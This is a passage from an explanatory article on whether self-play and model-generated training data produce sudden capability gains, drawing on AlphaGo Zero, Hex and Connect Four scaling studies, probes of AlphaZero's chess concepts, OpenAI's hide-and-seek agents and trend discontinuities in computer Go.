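# When Self-Play and Model-Generated Training Data Cause Sudden Capability Gains

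## What is a self-generated training loop, and what makes a gain sudden?

Most machine learning systems learn from material that people made or recorded, such as photographs, game records, web pages and answers from paid annotators. A self-generated training loop replaces some or all of that material with the system's own output. The model produces games, solutions or text, software turns part of that output into training data, and the newly trained model produces the next batch. The loop is a form of self-play when copies of a model compete with each other or set each other tasks. The idea goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. In the 2020s developers began to apply it widely to large language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots.

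Models trained in such loops might improve very fast if each round makes a better teacher for the next, but they should get worse if each round copies the mistakes of the last. Both happen, and many models improve for a while and then plateau. To tell these cases apart, we need to describe the loop clearly and be careful with the word "sudden", which people use for at least three different events.

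### The loop and its verifier

In every version of the loop, the model generates candidate outputs, a verifier judges whether they are good, software selects which ones to train on (or how much weight each gets), the model trains, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Verifiers differ enormously. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the process run without continuing human correction and that each round build on earlier ones. Outside critics, teacher models and automatic checkers may all take part, so "self" mostly refers to where the data comes from.

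The rules of a board game are about as good as a verifier gets, because they determine the winner without error and applying them takes almost no compute. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with random moves and trained only on games against itself, so its opponent always played at its own level. Before each move, a search looked ahead through possible continuations and usually found a better move than the program's neural network would have picked alone. The network then trained to predict both the search's choices and the game's winner, which made the next round of search stronger.

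A language model has no opponent as a board-game program does, so it needs another source of problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model in two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them. In the simplest kind of task, the proposer writes a short computer program and an input for it. The system runs the program in Python and records the output as the correct answer. Programs that crash are discarded. The solver then has to predict the output, and Python checks the prediction. In other tasks, the solver has to work out the input or the program instead. The solver gets a reward for a right answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate on the problem, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. For example, the proposer's reward is 0.75 for a problem solved in two of eight attempts and 0.125 for one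 solved in seven of eight.

Running Python code can confirm an answer, but not whether the problem was worth setting. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second check. Its loop works on 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each statement still without a proof, the proposer writes an easier, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at each, and the Lean compiler accepts or rejects them. A lightly tuned copy of the original model, which stays fixed throughout, grades the new statement for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is that grade multiplied by a difficulty score, so a convoluted statement of the right difficulty can still earn zero.

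Much synthetic data is made in a simpler way. A model writes text, a developer puts it in the next model's training set, and that model writes text for its successor. Unless the developer adds a filter, no verifier checks the text, so false sentences enter training as easily as true ones. Over repeated rounds, quality can fall, which researchers call model collapse.

The filter, if there is one, is often another model or the same one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined the generation-verification gap to measure whether a model can usefully judge itself. The gap is the average quality of a model's outputs after its own scores have filtered them, minus the average before. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right. If the model throws out half, and 25 of the remaining 50 are right, accuracy has gone from 40% to 50% and the gap is 10 points. If its scores are noise, the gap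 is zero and filtering produces no improvement for training to pass on. On school and competition mathematics, Song and colleagues found a gap of zero or less in small models such as Llama-2 7B under nearly every method of self-checking, although those models did get some answers right. With some methods, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew steadily with the compute used in the model's original training.

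A model can train on faulty reasoning even when the answer key is correct. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that reaches the right answer, 45, despite a line stating that 9 × 5 = 50. A verifier that compares only final answers keeps this solution, so the model trains on the false line, whereas a verifier that recomputes every step rejects it.

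### Ratings and win rates

For games the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player should win a share

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their games, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 150 points gives 1/(1 + 0.42), or about 70%. A lead of 400 gives 91%, which is ten wins for every loss, and each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

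A smooth rise in rating can therefore look abrupt in a table of results. Suppose a program gains 50 points a week and always plays the same fixed opponent. At 400 points behind, it wins 9% of its games. Sixteen weeks later, at 400 points ahead, it wins 91%. The win rate rises fastest when the two are almost evenly matched, going from 36% to 64% in four weeks, even though nothing about the training changed in that time.

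### Three events that people call sudden

One kind of sudden gain is a steep rise within a single training run. A score stays low for most of training, then climbs nearly to its final level in a small fraction of the run. Usually only the developer sees this.

The public sees only the step between one released model and the next, which can be large simply because releases are infrequent. At the same underlying pace, a company that releases once a year shows steps four times as large as one that releases every quarter. DeepMind (2017) put AlphaGo Lee at about 3,700 Elo points and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000, a very large step, but we can't infer the shape of the curve between them from two ratings.

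A break in the public trend is a result far above what years of earlier work across the field would have led a reasonable observer to expect. This differs from a steep rise within a run, because a run can rise steeply in the middle and finish where the trend predicted, or improve smoothly and finish far above it.

All three differ from a lasting change in the rate of progress. A score that has been rising 10 points a year could gain 60 points in one year and then return to 10 a year, or it could start rising 20 points every year. After five years, either path leaves it 100 points higher. Only the first path includes a sudden gain, but the score on that path is back to rising at its old rate, while on the second it is still rising twice as fast. The same distinction applies within a training run, where a steep climb may end in a plateau, and across releases, where one big step followed by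 ordinary ones leaves the pace unchanged.

### How steep is steep?

For the rise within a run there is a convenient formula. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied a loop in which a language model writes solutions to a fixed set of mathematics problems, automatic checkers mark the answers, and the model trains on the marked solutions. They found that scores on held-out problems follow a sigmoid, or S-curve:

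R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount C of training compute, measured in GPU-hours (hours of work by a graphics processor). R0 is the starting score and A is the plateau. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

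B determines how much compute must increase to take the rise from 10% to 90% complete. If f is the fraction of the rise that is complete, rearranging the formula gives C = Cmid × (f/(1 − f))^(1/B). The ratio f/(1 − f) is 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes 81^(1/B) times the compute. That is 81 times at B = 1, 9 times at B = 2, and 3 times at B = 4.

The measured values of B are modest. Khatri and colleagues fitted B = 1.70 to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the extended curve matched the second half closely. That value implies that going from a tenth of the gain to nine tenths takes a thirteenfold increase in compute. On a constant number of processors, a run that reached a tenth after one day would reach nine tenths on about day thirteen. In a separate comparison, two versions of the rule that converts marks into updates gave B values of 1.77 and 2.01,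 which imply increases of roughly twelvefold and ninefold.

However, these fits leave out the fastest part of training. Khatri and colleagues start theirs at about 1,500 GPU-hours because the score rises steeply, almost in a straight line, before that point. Bailey and colleagues, who fitted the same curve to their theorem-proving loop, discarded the data from before the loop had generated 100,000 outputs for a similar reason. A moderate B describes the long middle and end of a run and doesn't rule out a burst at the start.

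It is also hard to tell, partway through a run, how much of the rise is over. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sigmoid with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Over the range used for fitting, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then extended two runs to almost twice that compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. An estimate of the ceiling from the early data would have been a guess, and any estimate of steepness depends on the ceiling.

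Steepness also depends on the metric. The sigmoid has the same shape as the Elo formula, so if a program gains a fixed number of rating points for every tenfold increase in compute, its win rate against a fixed opponent follows the sigmoid exactly, with B equal to that number divided by 400. For example, if a program gains 800 points per tenfold increase, its rating is a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, while its win rate follows a sigmoid with B = 2.

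### Breaks in the trend

For the public trend, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* offers a useful definition. It measures a discontinuity in years of past progress. In its worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A discontinuity of more than ten years counts as moderate, and one of more than a hundred as large. It is "robust" if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departs from an established trend, which excludes stray points in thin or erratic data.

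The investigation covered 37 technological trends and found ten events with large, robust discontinuities, including the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles. About a third of the trends had at least one such discontinuity, and they occurred on average once per thousand years of a trend's history. These figures are best read as an upper bound, because the researchers deliberately looked for technologies that people had suggested were discontinuous.

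How sudden a gain looks depends heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, which arguably fits the data better.

Discontinuities in AI are hard to measure in years of progress because AI trends are short and fast and many tests have a maximum score. If results on a test have been rising 10 percentage points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require an impossible jump of more than 100 points. Open-ended scales such as Elo avoid this problem. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a 2007 jump in computer chess rating records worth a bit over five years of progress.

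AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero. The first Xootr scooter took the world's stock of Xootr scooters from none to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress by this arithmetic but is unimportant. The group argues that a truly important first step would also show up in some older, broader measure. That seems right for most technologies. But the exclusion means that when a model scores 20% on problems no earlier model could solve, the method can't be applied until someone finds a broader measure with a history.

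AI Impacts treats lasting changes in the rate of progress separately from jumps. After one jump, it keeps judging new results against the old trend; after two in a row, it generally starts a new, faster trend at the third point. Jumps and changes of rate seem to go together. Fifteen of the trends showed a sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a discontinuity, though this was a quick count that the researchers wanted someone to check. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development would count as a change of rate. As AI Impacts points out, each step would be only a little faster than the last, although if the pace picked up quickly enough, the effect on onlookers would be much the same as that of a jump.

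Steady progress can produce a sudden jump when the measure people track registers that progress only past some threshold. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and liners had been getting a little faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were also improving in speed and range, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could carry enough fuel to get across. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had had the range to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Tracking aircraft range, rather than crossing speed, would have given warning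 of the jump.

Self-generated loops contain thresholds of this kind. Suppose a solver attempts each problem eight times per round. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, it produces at least one correct solution in about 8% of rounds, so the problem hardly contributes to training. Once its success rate on that problem reaches 10%, it produces at least one in 57% of rounds.

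## Does skill rise smoothly when a program trains against itself?

If self-generated training loops often crossed thresholds like this, their training curves should have kinks. Board games are a good place to check because researchers can save copies of a program throughout training and have them play each other. Ratings in these games mostly rise smoothly, but researchers who looked inside a program or tracked one skill at a time found changes that took only a small fraction of the run.

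### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself. It has a single neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a value that predicts the result from −1 (the player to move will lose) to +1 (that player will win). The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move of a training game, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree of possible continuations, choosing the move with the highest Q + U at each step. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times earlier simulations chose it.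 The bonus favours moves with a high probability but shrinks each time a move is chosen, so the choice gradually depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move along the path.

Each move's share of the visits then becomes its training target. Suppose the network gives 60% to a capture and 10% to a quiet move, but the capture loses a large group of stones four moves later. The first simulations mostly follow the capture and reach positions with poor values, so the capture's average value falls and the search shifts to other moves. It might finish with 300 visits to the capture, 1,200 to the quiet move and 100 to everything else, which makes the targets 19%, 75% and 6%.

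When the game ends, each position goes into the training data with the search's probabilities π and the final result z, which is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network's probabilities p and value v to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's.

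The search is a better training target than the network's own choice because it evaluates more than the current position. The network assesses that position in a single pass. The search applies the same network to many later positions, where a tactical sequence has already played out and its result is easier to evaluate, and then averages the evaluations, so some of the errors cancel. The search also uses the actual rules, so if a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores the board and doesn't need the network's estimate. Silver and colleagues therefore describe the search as a "policy improvement operator" because it takes in one way of choosing moves and returns a better one. Training copies the improvement into the network, and the next search starts from the improved network.

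This would stop working if the network played as well without search as with it, because the target would then contain nothing new. AlphaGo Zero never got close to that point. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. By the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

To guard against bad updates, the program also tested its latest network after every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best network so far. The latest network took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, so the program could improve in quite small steps. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) likewise describes each iteration as improving the system "by a small amount".

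### The training curve

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours, it played greedily for captures, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours, it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits used in Lee Sedol's match. Silver and colleagues report that learning "progressed smoothly throughout training", without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had suggested.

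A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The researchers then rated several programs in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating | Source of its training data |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | Self-play from random moves |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Human games, then self-play |
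| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | Self-play from random moves |

AlphaGo Zero's 327-point Elo lead over AlphaGo Master predicts that it would win 87% of games between them. In a separate 100-game match with two hours per side, it won 89. Researchers disagree about whether these results broke the trend in computer Go, but that disagreement is about the improvement from one program to the next. AlphaGo Zero's skill rose smoothly during its training run.

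The 55% test may have caused some of the smoothness, since it kept weak networks from producing data. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, used the same basic loop for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but always generated games with the latest network. The test was evidently not essential, because AlphaZero still overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours, the leading shogi program, Elmo, in under two hours, and AlphaGo Lee in eight. In Go, the finished program beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

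AlphaZero's rise took only four hours mostly because of its hardware. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games, and four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. A developer can shorten the training time by buying more machines, so the speed of a rise doesn't show whether the rating curve was smooth.

### Looking for spikes in Hex

One run in one game is weak evidence for a general rule. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied the question systematically by applying the AlphaZero algorithm to Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The game suits this study because the board can be any size and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones could therefore set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each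 model was.

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The models ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute, and rated them by playing them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

Each run traced a rough sigmoid, starting at the level of random play, climbing, and levelling off. Jones then took the best rating that any model reached at each amount of compute. On every board size, this frontier was flat at first, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, then went flat again at perfect play. Adding one to the board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7. For the compute needed to do any better than random, the paper's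 text gives a factor of 4, but its fitted coefficients imply one closer to 2.

Those coefficients also show that the increase in compute needed to go from random to perfect play depends on the difficulty of the game. On the 9×9 board, random play is about 1,860 points below perfect play, and closing that gap takes roughly 4,400 times as much compute. On the 3×3 board, the gap is only 240 points, and closing it takes three times as much. A very simple skill can therefore go from nothing to perfect within a narrow range of compute, even when it improves smoothly as compute increases.

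On the rising part of the line, a model with twice the training compute of another leads it by about 150 points, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30 and 0.30 × 500 = 150. It should win about 70% of their games. With four times the compute, it leads by 300 points and should win about 85%. Each doubling adds the same 150 points anywhere on this part of the line.

Jones says that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time, a little less often than the slope implies. In Jones's toy model, each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins exactly two thirds of the time. Training in Hex may similarly amount to accumulating a pool of strategies, with the win going to whoever has the best one, but Jones cautions that the match could be a coincidence.

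Jones found no spikes in the curves, though he had not known beforehand whether there would be any. A spike at some level of compute might have meant that the model had learned a key insight, and a spike at some board size might have meant that the game had become complex enough for a new insight to matter. The frontiers from small boards also predicted those for larger boards, and the predictions improved quickly as he added more board sizes.

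This result has some limits. Plotting the best of many models at each level of compute produces a line that can't go down, which can hide irregularities in single runs. Each full run had 21 snapshots, too few to show the shape of a very short burst. Elo ratings are valid only if players can be ranked from weakest to strongest, which fails in games where strategies beat each other in a circle. Jones also warns that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex, with its very simple rules.

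Skill rises in a straight line only when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so progress on a fixed set of machines slows over time. A program that gains 500 points between day 1 and day 10 doesn't gain the next 500 until day 100.

### The flat part at the start

Jones's models needed a certain amount of compute before they could beat random play. In a larger game, this period without improvement could last indefinitely. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem in an online strategy game where two players build up armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. The program started from random play and got a reward only for winning or losing. On a normal map the generals are at least 17 steps apart, so a player moving at random hardly ever captures one, and nearly all the games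 give the program nothing to learn from.

The researchers solved this by starting the generals two to six cells apart. Whenever the program could win 60% of 512 games against a random opponent, they increased the distance, reaching the full-sized game at the fifth stage. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It trained only against its own current version, without a library of past opponents or any human games.

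A designer can thus turn a long period without progress into manageable steps. Without such help, a program that eventually got lucky might seem to have improved suddenly. Straka and colleagues also found that a network using parameters averaged over the course of training played better than the latest version. They think this is partly because averaging smooths out abrupt changes that a single training iteration makes to how the program plays.

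### Other games, and two where bigger was worse

Skill also rose smoothly in games other than Hex. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. In both games, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until the programs approached perfect play. Ratings rose the same way with network size when compute was plentiful.

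The slopes were much gentler than in Hex. Neumann and Gros report them as exponents, and multiplying an exponent by 400 gives the Elo points gained per tenfold increase. The exponent for compute was 0.55 in both games, or 220 points, so a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about 59% of the time. Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ so much, but suggest the choice of games or the fact that Jones's networks grew in depth as well as width.

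*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that when Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, playing strength measured in odds follows a power law. Ten times the compute multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 20 in Hex and by about 3.5 in Connect Four. Returns appear to accelerate in Hex and diminish in Connect Four, but the odds rise smoothly in both games.

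However, larger networks do not always play better. In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained programs on checkers and on Oware, an African game of capturing seeds. Playing strength rose with network size up to a certain point, then abruptly began to fall. The programs had not reached perfect play before the decline, because Oware programs trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

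The likely cause is how often different positions come up. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common position turns up about a tenth as often as the most common one. Nearly all the common positions are openings. In Oware and checkers, players keep removing pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty boards. These endings are therefore also among the most common positions. Large Oware networks predicted the results of endings better than small ones but were worse at openings, where good judgement matters far more. The largest network's errors on openings fell at first, then stopped falling, and grew again late in training.

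Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgot what it had learned about openings as it fitted the endings. The results of endings are fixed, while the best estimate for an opening changes as the players improve. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem. The most abrupt change in skill in these board-game studies was a loss.

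Each of these relationships also describes a single training method, and a better method can move the whole line. In Silver and colleagues' tests, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points in Go, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. At the slope Jones found in Hex, gaining 1,200 points would take about 250 times as much compute. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) gives a more recent example from Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Its program, Ataraxos, was far stronger than an earlier one that had fallen short of the top human players, and the compute cost of its self-play training was roughly 1/500th as high. People comparing the two programs would see a large jump, even if each program's rating had climbed steadily during training.

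### Ratings are smoother than scores

Part of the smoothness comes from how skill is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs on two single-player video games. This was not self-play, but they still rated the programs against each other. Two programs played the same set of levels, and whichever scored higher on a level won it. The Elo ratings computed from these contests rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, and small runs predicted the ratings of runs up to a hundred times larger.

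The average game score was much less regular than the rating. A game's points need not track learning, so a small improvement in play might earn a large bonus while a big improvement earns nothing. A rating depends only on who did better, not on the size of the bonus. Zheng and colleagues also found that, although the overall trend was steady, the best network size in the game Craftax fell as compute increased over one range, then rose again. They argue that we shouldn't expect scaling laws to hold in every environment.

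A smoothly rising rating is therefore good evidence that a program's overall ability to beat its rivals is growing steadily, but much weaker evidence about any particular skill.

### What changed inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps and examined the network at many points along the way. For each of many human chess concepts, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the concept from the network's internal activity. If the probe does well on new positions, the network contains that information in an easily readable form.

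For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 steps, and then their accuracy rose sharply. The researchers also measured how much each concept contributed to the network's prediction of the winner. Material (the total worth of the pieces) began to contribute at around 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility made no detectable contribution until after 8,000 steps, and their contribution grew substantially only from about 32,000.

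The program's choice of openings changed over much the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the network spread its probability almost evenly over all first moves. It then adopted 1.e4, the king's pawn advance that human players have favoured for centuries, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability it gave to the four most common human replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues compare this to the "phase transition"-like shifts that other researchers had seen in language models.

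The program's overall strength also rose very fast during the period when the concepts appeared, and then more slowly. The researchers played versions from different stages of training against each other, 100 games at a time. The version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 by 100 games to 0, which is compatible with any lead above roughly 600 Elo points. The version at 64,000 then scored 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss against the one at 32,000, a lead of about 360 points. For the next doubling, the paper lists 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games but suggest a lead of a little over 200 points. Three comparisons are too few to show whether there was a real kink or just the steep part of an ordinary sigmoid.

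Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reviewed the games without having seen the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges. By 32,000 steps, in his view, the program valued material well, and later versions improved mainly at attacking and defending the king. This fits the order in which the concepts gained weight in the network's predictions.

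All this happened while the program was far weaker than the AlphaZero that became famous. In the original chess run, the program overtook Stockfish at 300,000 steps, more than nine times as far into training as step 32,000. At that run's pace, the first 32,000 steps took about 26 minutes, and the switch to 1.e4 would have taken eight minutes.

Some of the abrupt changes had little to do with playing strength. In one important opening, Black has two replies that experts now consider equally good. One training run gave 93% of its probability to the first, and another gave 89% to the second. In both runs the preference formed quickly and early. Someone tracking only the choice of move would have seen a dramatic shift, but skill probably didn't rise with it.

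A probe can show that a concept is readable from the network's activity, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The concept may also have been present earlier in a form too complicated for a linear formula to detect. The sharp rise would then reflect a reorganisation of knowledge the network already had.

A program can be strong overall and still lack an elementary skill. Human beginners at Go learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run diagonally across the whole board. Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, after many subtler ideas.

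A program's rating may rise smoothly even if it learns each skill abruptly, because the rating averages over many skills learned at different times. One theory of language models similarly holds that they learn separate pieces of knowledge one at a time, starting with the most commonly needed. Neumann and Gros tested this theory on AlphaZero, using board positions as the pieces. Their results only partly confirm the averaging explanation. The programs learned common positions before rare ones, as the theory predicts. But the theory also implies a sharp boundary between positions the network has learned and those it hasn't, and they found a gradual slope, perhaps because what a network learns about one position carries over to similar ones.

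### Hide-and-seek

If averaging explains the smoothness, sudden changes should be easiest to see in a game where a few tricks matter a lot. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied such a game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders got a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The seekers couldn't move at first, which gave the hiders some time to prepare. Neither side got a reward specifically for using the boxes or ramps.

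At first the players just ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes (single rounds of the game), the hiders began to push boxes together and lock them in place to form a shelter. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to climb in with a ramp. The hiders needed only about 10 million more to learn to counter this by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelter.

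The researchers thought that no new strategies would follow. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers discovered "box surfing". They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, and rode it across the floor, which worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything. Some 270 million episodes had passed since the ramp defence without a new strategy, so even a gap that long was poor evidence that no more would appear.

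The rewards are little help in judging whether the players were getting better overall, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides can improve greatly while the average reward stays the same. Baker and colleagues note that a new skill doesn't necessarily change a team's reward, and that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter box surfing, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock all the boxes. The researchers had to follow the stages by measuring how far the boxes and ramps moved and counting how many of them the players locked.

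The researchers also tested whether the players had learned anything more general, using separate tasks in navigation, building and keeping track of hidden objects. On some of these, players trained in hide-and-seek learned faster or ended with better scores than players starting from scratch. The differences were modest, which suggests that the striking new strategies came with only a small gain in general ability.

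Whether a strategy appeared at all could depend on a single training setting, such as the amount of experience in each update. With the standard amount, the players needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach the ramp defence. Halving it made little difference to the number of episodes, but with a quarter of the standard amount, training never converged.

The long waits between stages also depended on the players starting with no knowledge. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisits hide-and-seek, with one player on each side, using a pretrained model that can reason about what happened in a round and revise its approach. The model quickly arrived at tool-using strategies much like those of 2019, which the original players had needed long trial and error to find.

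## Did AlphaGo Zero break the trend in computer Go?

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly during training, but the AlphaGo programs together ended up roughly 7 to 14 years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. AlphaGo Zero itself added only about one of those years. Three writers on the future of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, have argued ever since about what this implies outside board games.

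### Computer Go before 2015

Amateur Go players start at around 30 kyu, work down to 1 kyu, and then climb the dan ranks from 1 to about 7. Professionals have a separate scale of nine dan ranks, which are closer together in strength. When amateurs of different ranks play, the weaker player gets free moves at the start, called handicap stones, and each stone makes up for roughly one rank.

The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and took about thirty more years to pass the best professionals. Progress in between was slow and uneven. A prize competition that ran until 2000 matched top programs against strong young players, with smaller and smaller handicaps. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports that the programs gained a little under one stone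 a year. In one year the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen, and in another three years it didn't fall at all.

Faster processors hardly helped Go programs for about six years after 2000. Chess programs could use them to look further ahead, but Go programs couldn't, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. That changed in 2006 with a form of tree search that judges moves by playing out many quick games. Zen, a leading program, improved by close to one dan a year on a public Go server between 2009 and 2013. By 2012 the best programs had reached 4 or 5 dan. In 2013 another program, Crazy Stone, beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9-dan professional, after receiving a four-stone handicap.

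### Four programs in two years

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) also reports its results against other programs. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. It still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen when those programs were given four free moves.

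DeepMind now calls that version AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero that October.

To convert these ratings into years, we need a starting point and a rate. DeepMind put Crazy Stone at about 1,900 on the same scale. Silver and colleagues treat one amateur dan as roughly 230 Elo points, so a little under one dan a year comes to about 200 points a year. The last column of the table is each program's gain over the previous one, divided by 200, minus the number of years between them.

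| Program | Date | Hardware when playing | Elo rating | Years ahead of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | varied | about 1,900 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 | 6.2 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) | 3,739 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 0.9 |

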